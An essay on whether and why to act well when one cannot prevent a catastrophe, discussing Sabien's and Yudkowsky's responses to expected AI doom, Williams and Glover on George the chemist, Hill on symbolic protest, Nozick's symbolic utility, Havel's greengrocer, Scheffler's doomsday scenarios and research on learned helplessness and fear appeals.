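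She gives up little only if "her best" means whatever is most likely to win. If she thinks playing her best means hitting spectacular volleys, she may lose to someone who patiently returns the ball. So her internal goal has to be defined in terms of the external one, as doing her best to win.

White makes a similar point about Stoics who aim only to "do their best" to visit their parents. If it was puzzling why a Stoic would aim to do something indifferent, it is just as puzzling why he would aim to do his best to do it. Likewise, it makes sense for the civil servant to do her best to prevent a pandemic only if preventing it would be good. She can judge herself by her effort, but the effort is worthwhile because it might help.

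### Sabien's way to be okay

Duncan Sabien applies an internal goal to the end of the world. Sabien (2023), in *A Way To Be Okay*, says that he thinks it very likely that AI will kill him before his child's twelfth birthday, and that nothing he tries will prevent this. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. You have not failed by leaving undone something you could never have done.
2. You can choose what counts as winning, and you shouldn't choose something that other people or events control.
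3. People feel okay only if they have a plan and expect it to succeed.
4. If your plan requires being alive in thirty years, you may have no reason to expect it to succeed.
5. Doing the best you can with what you have is a plan that you can make succeed.
6. So if you count that as winning, and think of yourself as someone who does it, even the end of the world can't take everything from you.

The first step is about what Sabien calls fabricated options, which are choices that seem possible when you imagine them but never were. A man who lies awake thinking he should have worked twice as hard may already have been working as hard as he could. If so, working harder was never an option, and he lost nothing by not doing it. Sabien admits that many people need the opposite lesson, because they blame their circumstances for things they could have changed.

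Sabien has often given the advice in the second step to schoolchildren. If a girl will feel better only when her parents admit they treated her unfairly, she has chosen a "victory condition" that only her parents can meet, and they may be too stubborn to do so. When he explains this, many children are surprised to find they can choose a different condition.

The third step is the weakest, because it rests on a psychological theory that Sabien describes as somewhat obscure. Plenty of people seem to be fairly happy without much of a plan. The fifth step also needs care, because a stroke or severe depression can stop a person from trying at all. Sabien can answer that this person's best is whatever they can still do, but then winning may not feel like much.

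Sabien accepts that results matter. He gives the example of the American occupation of Afghanistan, which critics said had achieved nothing because the Taliban returned to power in 2021. He takes no position on whether the war was worth fighting, but he says that for nearly twenty years girls went to school and lived better lives than they would have otherwise. A catastrophe at the end of a period does not cancel the good that happened before it. This is a point about how to judge an outcome, and it would be true even if nobody had tried their best.

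In a postscript written after a discussion with a reader, Logan Strohl, Sabien said he thought he was "actually just wrong here" and that people should be "Potential Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase comes from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who describes a young man in love with a princess he can never marry. The young man gives up all hope of having her but goes on loving her. Sabien says that when he can't have something he values, he looks for another way to satisfy the deeper value behind it, and that he hadn't worked out how this fits into his essay. He seems to concede that choosing a new way to win is not enough, and that you sometimes have to face having lost the thing itself.

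### Is it sour grapes?

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story as a model for how people stop wanting what they can't get, and he called the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Someone who can't prevent a catastrophe and then says that all she ever wanted was to do her best seems to be doing much the same thing.

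The objection works quite well against the Stoics, who held that the grapes were never good. It works less well against Sabien, who says that he really wants to live and that the end of humanity would be a huge tragedy. He has changed how he judges himself, but he doesn't value survival any less.

Elster also distinguished the fox's change of mind, which happens without his noticing, from deliberately changing what you want. He thought that the fox's kind of change usually makes you think less of what you can't have, while the deliberate kind usually makes you think more of what you can have. This distinction helps Sabien, because his change is deliberate and he openly gives his reasons for it.

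To check whether she still wants an outcome, a person can imagine that it has become achievable. Suppose a reliable friend tells the woman in the drought that the city will have enough water if she persuades her whole street to save water. If she feels relieved and starts knocking on doors, she never stopped wanting the city to have water. If the news annoys her because she had already made her peace with the drought, her conduct standard has turned into sour grapes. Kierkegaard's young man would pass this test, because he would still marry the princess if he could.

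### Who decides what your best is?

If you can choose what counts as success, you can choose something easy. Suppose talking to a neighbour takes the woman half a unit of effort, and one neighbour in four agrees to stop watering. Each household that stops produces a net benefit of 6 units, which is 10 for the water minus 4 for the garden. Each conversation therefore produces 1.5 units of benefit on average, or 1 unit after subtracting her effort. She talks to three neighbours, goes home to watch television, and says that she did her best. She could have visited ten more neighbours, and those visits would have added 10 units on average after subtracting her effort.

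Sabien's idea of fabricated options makes this easier to excuse. If she is the only judge of how much more she could have done, she can always say the fourth conversation was never possible. Sabien says that "best" means the best a person can realistically do, and that a higher standard is itself a fabricated option. This protects people from exhausting themselves over an impossible ideal, but it doesn't help them tell whether a standard is impossible or they just don't want to meet it.

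Aristotle's account of skills gives a better answer. He thought a public speaker's job is to find the means of persuasion that exist in each case. A speaker who didn't use an obvious argument that would have moved the audience did his job badly, however hard he tried. Similarly, the standard for treating a patient properly comes from medicine, not from the doctor's own feelings. A doctor who bled his patients with great dedication would not meet the standard of modern medicine.

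The woman can use a standard like this by asking what a sensible person with her time, health and knowledge would have done. If she was ill that week, three visits may have been her best. She could also decide on a number of visits before she starts and tell a friend, much as the engineer wrote down in advance when she would leave the rocket team. This can protect her from asking too much or too little of herself. If she settles on ten houses, for example, she can stop after the tenth without feeling guilty.

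### Learning from results

An archer who thinks that aiming well is all that matters might stop looking at where his arrows land. This would be a mistake even by his own standard, because where they land is his best evidence of how well he aims.

An archer can learn little from one miss, since the wind can spoil a good shot. But if he keeps missing, he should think again, like the rocket team with its failed tests. After ten misses in a row, he shouldn't blame the wind unless good archers beside him are missing as often.

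Defenders of a conduct standard can therefore say that responding to results is part of good conduct. Sabien's "best" is the best a person can do given what she has, including evidence. If five neighbours have shut the door on her, doing her best may mean trying a different approach with the sixth.

Yudkowsky spent his teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now thinks was a mistake. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he says he reviewed what he had done wrong, changed his policies, and published some of the changes in a long series of essays about reasoning. He learned from the result without making a great show of regret or punishing himself for it.

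Catastrophes make this harder because nobody gets ten tries at the same one. The woman in the drought has to learn from smaller results that come sooner, such as how many people agreed to save water and whether their lawns are brown a week later.

### "It's not about me"

Sabien recommends building your identity on being a person who does her best. One might object that this is self-centred during a catastrophe affecting billions of people. An official who goes home during an epidemic and asks herself whether she was true to her values may be thinking about herself when she should be thinking about the people at risk.

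Yudkowsky's later essay supports this objection. When journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he sometimes answers that he remembers "it's not about me". He describes someone who believed they were about to build a human-level AI, met him, and began agonising over how they had almost destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near success, but Yudkowsky thinks the agonising would have been a mistake even if they had been close, because almost destroying the world would have mattered far more than their guilt. He sides with President Truman against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer told Truman after the war that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman was furious. In Yudkowsky's view, Oppenheimer was trying to make nuclear weapons a story about his own remorse.

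This criticism of guilt is unfair in some cases. A person who feels terrible about a mistake may be more careful next time, and Oppenheimer went on to argue for international control of atomic energy. But Yudkowsky is right that remorse can take time and attention away from the problem.

The best reply on Sabien's behalf is that a standard for judging yourself doesn't have to be what you think about while you act. An archer who judges himself by his aim still looks at the target when he shoots. If he looked at his own elbow, he would shoot badly. Sabien says that he avoids basing his identity on success partly because doing so would make him erratic, unstrategic and perhaps hopelessly depressed, and so less useful in preventing the disaster. Someone who has settled the question of her own worth may find it easier to stop thinking about herself. (Whether people who adopt this attitude actually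 feel better is a question for psychologists.)

The objection does succeed against a person who cares more about her record than about the result. Suppose the woman in the drought could choose between a summer in which she does everything right and the city runs dry, and one in which she is lazy and heavy rain fills the reservoir. If she prefers the first, she is like Jon, who had a reason to hope for a severe landslide because it would let him rescue more people. She should hope for rain, though she can still think less of herself for being lazy.

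Yudkowsky doubts that many readers can copy his methods, but one reader said that the difficulty is often not knowing what a sane response would be, for instance if you had always wanted to leave a mark on the world and it is about to end. The answer in the discussion was that you can start with the plan "Stay still, die quietly", which is better than going crazy, and replace it when you think of something better. That may be true, but it doesn't help you find a better plan.

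### Oppenheimer and the Bhagavad Gita

The *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, contains one of the most famous statements of the view that you should judge yourself by your conduct. Before a great battle, its hero, the archer Arjuna, sees his cousins and teachers in the opposing army and puts down his bow because he doesn't want to kill them. His charioteer, the god Krishna, tells him to fight. In verse 47 of the second chapter, Krishna says that Arjuna has a right to action but never to its fruits. He tells Arjuna not to act for the sake of the results or become attached to doing nothing.

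Arjuna objected to fighting largely because he expected the war to destroy his family, and Krishna's advice greatly weakens that objection. In the *Gita*, Arjuna should follow his duty instead of weighing results, and because he belongs to the warrior class, his duty is to fight in a just war. Mohandas Gandhi, who also treasured the book, read the battle as an allegory of a struggle within each person and found support for non-violence in the same teaching. Two readers can therefore both accept Krishna's advice to give up the fruits of action and still disagree completely about whether to fight.

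Oppenheimer read the *Gita* in Sanskrit and kept returning to it. In *The Gita of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the historian James Hijiya (2000) argues that it helped him keep building the atomic bomb despite his doubts. In Hijiya's view, Oppenheimer thought a scientist's duty was to do the scientific work, while political leaders' duty was to decide how to use it. In June 1945 he and three other scientists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly against Japan. They also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

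Oppenheimer did superbly if he is judged only by whether he did his work well and without attachment to the results. But the physicist Joseph Rotblat could have passed the same test. He had joined the project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, and he left in late 1944 when he learned the Germans had given up. Both men could say they had done their duty as they understood it. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised against an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb, so he evidently didn't think scientists must always help build whatever weapon is possible.

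A rule that everyone should stick to their own role would not settle these cases. If the scientist only builds, the general only plans and the pilot only flies, the outcome depends on the few people whose role is to decide, and nobody else will stop them if they are wrong. The rule would also excuse a chemist who makes nerve gas for a government that is sure to use it.

Judging yourself by your conduct therefore requires a separate account of which conduct is right, and for acts like these that account has to include their likely effects. Rotblat's decision made sense because of a fact about Germany. Whether Oppenheimer should have stayed depends on what he could have known in 1945 about how many people the bomb would kill, how many would die if the war went on without it, and whether other countries would soon build their own.

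## Is there reason to act well when it will change nothing?

When Joseph Rotblat resigned, the other physicists carried on without him and had atomic bombs ready within a year. Any defence of his decision must therefore rest on something other than its effect on the bomb. Philosophers have suggested several possible reasons for an act that will not affect a catastrophe. Some are based on the act's other effects, which are easy to overlook, and some do not depend on effects at all.

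### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Bernard Williams describes a similar choice in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife's job leaves nobody to look after their small children properly. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will probably push the research faster.

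The argument for taking the job is about replaceability:

1. If George refuses, someone else will do the research, and do it faster.
2. Only the difference an act makes to what happens can count for or against it.
3. If George accepts, the research will go more slowly and his family will be better off.
4. So George should accept.

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He noticed that it would excuse almost anyone, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. But he found it hard to refute, because he agreed that consequences are what count. His best reply is that people who use the argument usually overlook some of the consequences.

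For example, a scientist who turns down weapons work can look for a more useful project, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he takes the job, and slightly worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead took the job and worked as slowly as he could without being fired, he would have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts he could keep that habit out of the rest of his life.

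These effects might or might not justify refusing. Glover admits that we can always change the story to make them smaller. If the scientist is so obscure that nobody will notice what he does, and he has a large family to feed and no other job prospects, taking the post could have better consequences overall.

Some people would say that George should ask what would happen if everyone accepted such jobs. The philosopher David Lyons argued that this question gives the same answer as the original one if you describe the act fully. "What if every chemist worked on weapons?" leaves out the fact that someone keener would otherwise get the job. If every chemist in that position accepted, the research would still go more slowly.

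Fairness could be a reason to do your part even when nobody needs it. Suppose the woman in the drought knows that 700,000 other households will save water, far more than the city requires. She can keep her garden without harming anyone, but her neighbours might reasonably resent it. Glover thinks such complaints are sound only if other people have to work harder because of you, as they would if you stopped helping to push a car up a hill. But according to Pomona College's lecture notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019*, unfairness can be bad even when it adds to nobody's burden. If so, she has a reason to save water. This reason depends on other people doing their share, so it gives little reason to act to someone who is almost alone in trying to prevent a catastrophe.

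### George's integrity

Williams rejects the second premise of the argument about George. He thinks it leads to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that you are just as responsible for what you fail to prevent as for what you do. In his view, this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some people build their lives around commitments, such as opposition to chemical weapons.
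2. If only consequences count, such a person must drop a commitment whenever other people's plans make dropping it the best option.
3. Someone who was always ready to do this would be cut off from his own convictions, and his actions would no longer really express them.
4. So a theory on which only consequences count attacks a person's integrity.

Williams objects to treating George's opposition to the weapons as just one more source of satisfaction or discomfort, and he says in Smart and Williams that it is not hard to see that George should refuse. His objection does not rest on how miserable George would be in the laboratory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, can count that misery along with everything else and may find it outweighed.

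Williams is much less sure about his other example. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but denies that this is obvious. So integrity, as he understands it, doesn't always outweigh consequences, and he gives no rule for when it does.

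Integrity also can't show which commitments deserve respect. George's rival may have built his life around weapons research. If a deep commitment is a reason to act on it, he has as much reason to take the job as George has to refuse it. To explain why George's commitment is better, we need to mention what the weapons do to people.

Glover adds that you can overrule a moral feeling without losing your identity. He might feel revulsion at hearing about experiments on animals, then consider the experiments' value to medicine and decide that his first reaction was too strong. An atheist who grew up in a religious family may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning, and he is right to ignore the guilt. Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, that a lapsed Catholic wants to be entirely free of the feeling that he ought to go to Mass, whereas George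 wants to keep his hatred of chemical weapons. Even a utilitarian would usually want George to keep it.

### Is refusing self-indulgent?

If George refuses, he keeps his hands clean, but his family struggles and the weapons arrive sooner. Glover thinks people who refuse in such cases can care too much about their own virtue. He discusses the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. To show what is wrong with being possessive about virtue, he retells a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was giving an onion to a beggar, so an angel holds out the onion and starts to pull her to safety. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away and shouts that it is her onion. The onion breaks, and she falls back in.

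Williams agrees that moral self-indulgence is a real fault, but he thinks it is a fault of motive. A generous man thinks about what someone needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. A utilitarian can have the same fault if his picture of himself as a benefactor of humanity matters more to him than the people he helps.

He then argues that people who act with integrity need not have this fault. A person with integrity acts on whatever he cares about most deeply, so integrity is not itself a motive, as generosity is. If George is thinking about people choking on gas, he is not thinking about himself. A person might say "not through me" because he is afraid of being tainted, because he is too proud to let others force him to act, or because he hates killing, so we can't tell his motive from those words alone.

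This defends George's character well, but it doesn't show that he should refuse, because someone can have excellent motives and still make the wrong choice. Glover says that if Jim refused to shoot because he couldn't bring himself to do it, we would see a fine trait that was too strong in him. If Jim instead said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, the story of the onion would apply.

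Williams doubts that we can separate judging the act from judging the person so neatly. Suppose it is good that Jim is the kind of man who can't shoot a captive, and such a man would be bound to refuse. Williams asks what it would then mean to call his refusal wrong, since we don't want Jim to have been a different kind of man. One answer is that the judgement can help people who have more time to think than Jim, who has a few minutes and a gun in front of him. George, for example, can go home and discuss the offer with his wife.

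### Dissociating yourself from a wrong

People often protest against things they can't stop. Thomas Hill's *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979) asks whether such protest has any point when the wrongdoers will not listen, the protester runs a risk, and the effects on everyone else are as likely to be bad as good. Some people say she can't stand by in silence, while others say she is being foolish or only wants to look pure.

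Hill defends some of these protests as ways of dissociating yourself from a wrong. We can set out the idea as an argument:

1. A person who belongs to a group that is doing something terrible is associated with it unless she dissociates herself.
2. She has a reason not to be associated with it, whether or not she can stop it.
3. By denouncing it, or refusing to take part, she can dissociate herself.
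4. So she has a reason to do so, even if the wrong will continue.

More recent philosophers have connected the first premise with complicity. *Desert and Dissociation* suggests that a person may become complicit in wrongdoing by failing to dissociate herself from it. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) gives the example of colleagues who know about sexual harassment and say nothing. In many such cases speaking up could help, so silence is wrong for an ordinary reason. To test Hill's view, we need a case where nothing the person does could help. Suppose a clerk learns that her government is going to use nerve gas on a village tomorrow, and she has no way to warn anyone. Her whole department is receiving a bonus for its work on the attack. Refusing the bonus won't prevent the attack, but most people would think less of her if she took the money.

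The argument applies only when someone is doing wrong, because protest and dissociation both require a wrongdoer. It therefore doesn't cover natural catastrophes such as a volcanic eruption or a comet impact. It is also weaker for people who have little connection with the wrongdoers. George has no link to the weapons laboratory unless he takes the job, so he only needs to refuse it and doesn't also have to speak out.

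A related puzzle is why a victim may fight back against an attacker she can't stop. Philosophers including Helen Frowe and Jeff McMahan say she is defending her moral standing or dignity. *Futile Resistance* argues instead that she is protesting, by expressing her rejection of the wrong. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says a fitting protest must target the people responsible, not be excessive, and be an adequate response to the wrong. The essay adds that signs and slogans may be inadequate against something as grave as apartheid, and that in the most serious cases adequate protest may require violence.

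That conclusion is hard to accept when the violence will achieve nothing. If a protest can't save anyone, the injuries it causes only add to the harm. The risk of unjustified violence is greater with catastrophes, since a person who believes that someone is about to end the world could think almost no response excessive, and she might be mistaken about the threat or about who is responsible. Refusing a bonus is much easier to justify, because the clerk bears the cost herself.

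### Nozick's symbolic utility

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to fit such reasons into decision theory in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He thought that when an act stands for something a person values, the act takes on some of that value, which he called symbolic utility. His examples include laws against drugs. Some people still support these laws after learning that they don't reduce drug use, because the laws stand for the aim of reducing it.

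Nozick combined symbolic utility with the two kinds of expected value that divide decision theorists over Newcomb's problem. One counts only what an act would cause, and the other also counts what it would be a sign of. Nozick noticed that people change their answers when the amounts change. Many who would normally take both boxes would leave the second one if it held only $1, and many who would normally take one box would take both if the second held $900,000. As Reason's *Evolution in Action* explains, he concluded that we can't be completely confident in either approach and should give some weight to each. His formula for the decision-value (DV) of an act is

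DV(act) = W_c × CEU(act) + W_e × EEU(act) + W_s × SU(act)

CEU is causal expected utility, EEU is evidential expected utility, and SU is symbolic utility. Each W is the weight that the corresponding utility should get.

Suppose George estimates that accepting the job would cause 8 units of benefit to his family and 4 units from slower research, minus 2 units for his own unhappiness. Its causal expected utility is then 10. Refusing would cause none of this, so its causal expected utility is 0. But his refusal would be a sign that other chemists like him will refuse too. He thinks the laboratory has a 15% chance of closing for lack of staff if he refuses and no chance if he accepts, and closing it would be worth 100 units. The evidential expected utility of refusing is therefore 15. The closure doesn't count towards causal expected utility because his refusal would not cause it. George also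 assigns a value of 10 to refusing because it stands for a world without such weapons, and −10 to accepting because it stands for giving in to them.

| | Causal | Evidential | Symbolic | DV with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | DV with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 10 | −10 | 6 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

George should accept under the first set of weights and refuse under the second. If the evidential weight stays at 0.2 and the weights add up to 1, he should refuse whenever the symbolic weight is more than about 0.23. The formula doesn't determine the symbolic weight, so he could decide what he wants to do and then pick weights that give that result. His rival could do the same by claiming that the job stands for love of his country.

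A person can limit this by choosing the weights in advance and using them for every decision. If George gives symbols a weight of 0.3 when he refuses the job, he should give them the same weight when he chooses between a moving memorial to the victims of gas attacks and a plain shipment of gas masks. He may find that he doesn't want symbols to count for so much. Fixed weights make him consistent, but two consistent people could still disagree about George's choice, and the formula can't be used to determine which is right.

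The weights matter less when acting well requires no sacrifice. Suppose a chemist with a comfortable job gets the same offer, and neither his income nor the pace of research depends on his answer. If the causal and evidential figures are equal for both options, any positive weight on symbolic utility favours refusing. Nozick's theory is therefore clearest when acting well changes nothing and requires no sacrifice, but George's family would lose a lot if he refused.

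### Havel's greengrocer

In "The Power of the Powerless" (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel describes the manager of a greengrocer's shop in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a sign that says "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window, among the onions and carrots. The manager has no opinion about the workers of the world. He displays the sign because everyone does and because he could get into trouble if he didn't. Havel thinks its real message is that the manager is obedient and would like to be left in peace.

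The greengrocer stops displaying the sign. He also stops voting in elections he knows are a farce and starts saying what he thinks at political meetings. Havel calls this living within the truth. The authorities move him to a lower-paid warehouse job and threaten his children's chances of higher education. The government is still in power, so he might seem to have achieved nothing.

Havel disagrees, saying that the system depends on everybody pretending to accept it, so anyone who stops pretending shows others that they could stop too. In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Suppose a street has ten shopkeepers, including the greengrocer, who all secretly hate the sign. One of his nine neighbours would take his sign down if one other person had, another if two had, and so on up to nine. Nobody takes a sign down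 until the greengrocer does, and then all ten come down. But if the most willing neighbour needed to see two others act first, only the greengrocer's sign would come down. He can't tell beforehand which kind of street he lives on, because both have a sign in every window.

Glover calls such effects spirals and notes that it is very hard to predict where they start or how fast they grow. They also happen in real life. Havel's essay reached activists at the Ursus tractor factory near Warsaw in 1979, when they were close to giving up. One of them, Zbigniew Bujak, later said that the essay kept up their spirits. In 1980 he became a leader of Solidarity, the Polish trade union that helped end communist rule there.

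So the example is mostly about an effect that nobody could foresee, and a real greengrocer should say he has a small and unknown chance of changing something. That puts him in much the same position as a voter. He also has to consider bad effects, since the police might arrest his neighbours in response.

Havel does say that the greengrocer recovers his identity and dignity, a reason that doesn't depend on how other people react. If his shop had no customers and the regime were going to last a thousand years, only this reason would remain, and he might still be glad to stop lying. But his children would suffer much of the harm, and it is harder to justify giving up their education for his dignity than for a chance that they will live in a free country.

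### What keeps its point if humanity is about to end?

George and the greengrocer can assume that people will still exist in a hundred years. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how we would feel about our activities if we couldn't assume this. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after we die. In his doomsday scenario, you will live to a normal age, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death.

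Scheffler thinks most of us would be horrified and would lose interest in many of our projects. Some of the horror would be for our children and friends, who would die early. He removes this source of horror in a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone on Earth has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but humanity disappears when the youngest people die of old age.

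Scheffler expects that people would still lose interest in many of their projects. A scientist seeking a cure for cancer might see little point in going on if success was a long way off. A scholar or a composer might feel the same, even though their work doesn't seem meant to benefit future people. We all know that everyone now alive will die, and we manage to live with this fairly well. If we could not live nearly as well with the knowledge that nobody would come after us, he concludes, then in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

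This is a guess about how people would react, and nobody can test it properly. They might adapt, as people often do to bad news. People can also lose interest in something that is still worth doing. In the infertility scenario, a treatment ready in twenty years would help most of the people alive today, while one that took 120 years would help nobody. A scientist who gave up on the twenty-year treatment would be making a mistake, however understandable her despair.

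In her reply, published in the same book, the philosopher Susan Wolf suggests that people might recover some of their sense of purpose by caring for one another. The last generations would be frightened and sad, and comforting them would be as valuable as ever. Other activities might then regain their value too. For example, a violinist who saw no point in playing for posterity could still play for the people around her.

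Wolf also discusses Alvy Singer, a boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Most people find this funny, but if humanity's end in a hundred years would make our projects pointless, it isn't obvious why its end in a billion years wouldn't. Perhaps Alvy is right, or perhaps an early end would take away less than Scheffler thinks. The answer probably varies from project to project. Alvy's homework will be useful for decades if the universe lasts that long, while a plan to make humanity immortal would fail whether the end came in a hundred years or a billion. The value of caring for someone who is frightened tonight doesn't depend on when the world ends.

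In "On Living in an Atomic Age" (1948), C. S. Lewis advised his readers to live as they would have lived in the sixteenth century, when plague came to London almost every year, or in the Viking age. He argued that everyone they loved would die eventually even without the bomb, which had only added one more way to die early. He recommended that they keep working, praying, teaching, reading, bathing the children, playing tennis and talking to friends over a pint and a game of darts.

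Scheffler's scenarios reveal a weakness in this comparison. A Londoner who died of plague could expect other people to go on living in London, but a large enough nuclear war might leave nobody. Lewis does consider the end of humanity later in the essay. He says that scientists expect the universe to run down, so the bomb at most brings forward an end that was coming anyway. His own answer is religious. He argues that people belong partly to something beyond nature.

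Readers who don't share his faith can't use that answer, but they still have reason to do most of the things on his list, because an activity like bathing a child is worth just as much if the bomb falls next month. Teaching her long division would be worth much less, unless she enjoys it.

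## What does feeling powerless do to people, and which responses help?

A person can agree that bathing the children or refusing a job in a weapons laboratory is worthwhile and still feel too hopeless to get out of bed. Psychologists have studied what happens to animals and people who can't control something unpleasant, and whether changing people's beliefs or feelings makes them more likely to act. Most of these experiments involve small discomforts, strangers in need or climate change, so applying the results to nuclear war or AI takes some guesswork.

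### The dogs that didn't jump

In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone. They later put the dogs in a box where they could end a shock by jumping over a low hurdle. Other dogs learned to do this easily, but most of the previously shocked dogs never did.

Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, then graduate students in the laboratory, suspected that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. Their 1967 experiment, which Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) describe in *From helplessness to controllability*, had three groups. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and received identical shocks at the same moments, but nothing it did affected them. The third group received no shocks. When the researchers moved the dogs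 to the box with the hurdle, the first group learned to escape as well as the third, but the second group failed to learn.

In another experiment, dogs that first received shocks they could end, and then shocks they couldn't, still learned to jump the hurdle afterward. Seligman and Maier called this protection "immunization".

Seligman and Maier thought the dogs in the second group had noticed that a shock was equally likely to stop whether or not they acted, and expected this to stay true. In their view, this expectation gave the dogs less reason to try and made them slower to see when trying worked. Seligman and Maier called the result learned helplessness. Later experiments exposed people to loud tones they couldn't stop, or gave them problems they couldn't solve. According to *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia*, these people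 then had difficulties much like the animals'.

### Is helplessness really learned?

This theory never explained well why the dogs' passivity wore off after two or three days. If they had learned that effort was useless, it is odd that they forgot so soon.

Maier and Seligman revised their account in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). They now think that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged stress, and that animals learn that they have control. On this view, the shocks inclined both groups of dogs to give up, but pressing the panel taught the first group that they had control, which kept them from giving up. Both accounts predict the 1967 results, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

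Most of that evidence comes from rats, some of which can end a shock to the tail by turning a wheel. When a rat can't end the shocks, they strongly activate cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small brainstem region that releases serotonin. The same shocks affect these cells much less when the rat can end them. If researchers block the activity, the rat doesn't become passive afterwards. If they activate the cells with a drug, a rat that has had no shocks behaves as though it had been through shocks it couldn't end. Baratta and colleagues think that part of the prefrontal cortex detects control and calms the brainstem, and that learning control changes how the cortex responds to later shocks, which would explain immunization.

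*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* objects that the evidence for the revision is still insufficient. Much of the work used male rats, and a few days of passivity in a rat are very different from years of despair about the climate. Control also doesn't remove all the effects of stress. Baratta and colleagues point out that rats that could end the shocks had as large a rise in stress hormones as rats that couldn't. Someone doing useful work on a pandemic may feel as stressed as someone who can only watch.

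If the revision is right about people too, someone who gives up after months of bad news may just be worn down, without ever having concluded that her efforts are useless. In that case, a task with a visible result might help her more than arguing with her about probabilities. But if she organises a first-aid class and twenty people come, she learns that she can fill a class, but very little about whether she can affect a war.

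### When does fear lead to action?

People who warn about catastrophes often hope to frighten others into doing something. In 1992 Kim Witte, who studied health campaigns, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why this sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Suppose a villager reads a leaflet about the risk of wildfire:

1. She first judges how bad a fire would be and how likely it is to reach her. If the threat seems small, she throws the leaflet away.
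2. If it frightens her, she asks herself whether she could clear the dry brush around her house (self-efficacy) and whether clearing it would protect her (response efficacy).
3. If she believes both, she tries to control the danger, and clears the brush.
4. If she doubts either, she tries to control her fear. She might avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the leaflet is trying to manipulate her.

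The model therefore predicts that frightening people who see nothing useful they can do can make them less likely to act.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support part of this. *Appealing to Fear*, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect, and worked better if they included statements about efficacy. But the team found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. A stricter meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In these experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

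So it is sensible to tell frightened people what they can do, but there is only weak evidence that fear makes people do less when they don't believe they can act effectively. Most of this research is also about health, where an honest message can often be encouraging, as when a doctor tells a smoker that he can quit and that quitting works. It would be false to tell the villager that she can stop a nuclear war.

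*Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?* distinguishes self-efficacy, collective efficacy and participatory efficacy, which are worth separating for large dangers. The woman in the drought may be sure that she can stop watering her garden (self-efficacy) and that the city will have enough water if enough households save (collective efficacy), but doubt that her own saving contributes anything. She lacks only participatory efficacy, so she would learn nothing new from a leaflet about how well saving water works.

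People who hold these beliefs do seem more likely to act. In a study cited in *What motivates people to defend science*, people who believed more strongly in their own ability and in the effectiveness of a response were more willing to sign petitions about climate change, contact officials and attend rallies. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* reports that the link between worrying and saving energy depends on how much people expect saving energy to help. But these associations can't show that the beliefs cause the action, because people who already go to rallies have a reason to believe that rallies work.

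### People you can't help

Knowing about people you can't help may make you less willing to help those you can. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga named this effect in *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015). They had noticed that people in an earlier study were less willing to send clean water to a refugee camp of 250,000 people than to one of 11,000, even though the water could save 4,500 lives in either camp.

In one experiment, 94 Swedish students each earned 70 kronor and then read a request from a charity. Some read about one hungry child, either a girl called Rokia or a boy called Moussa. Others read about both and learned that their donation would go to one of them. Students who read about one child gave 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two gave 20.2, about a quarter less, although the money would help one child in either case.

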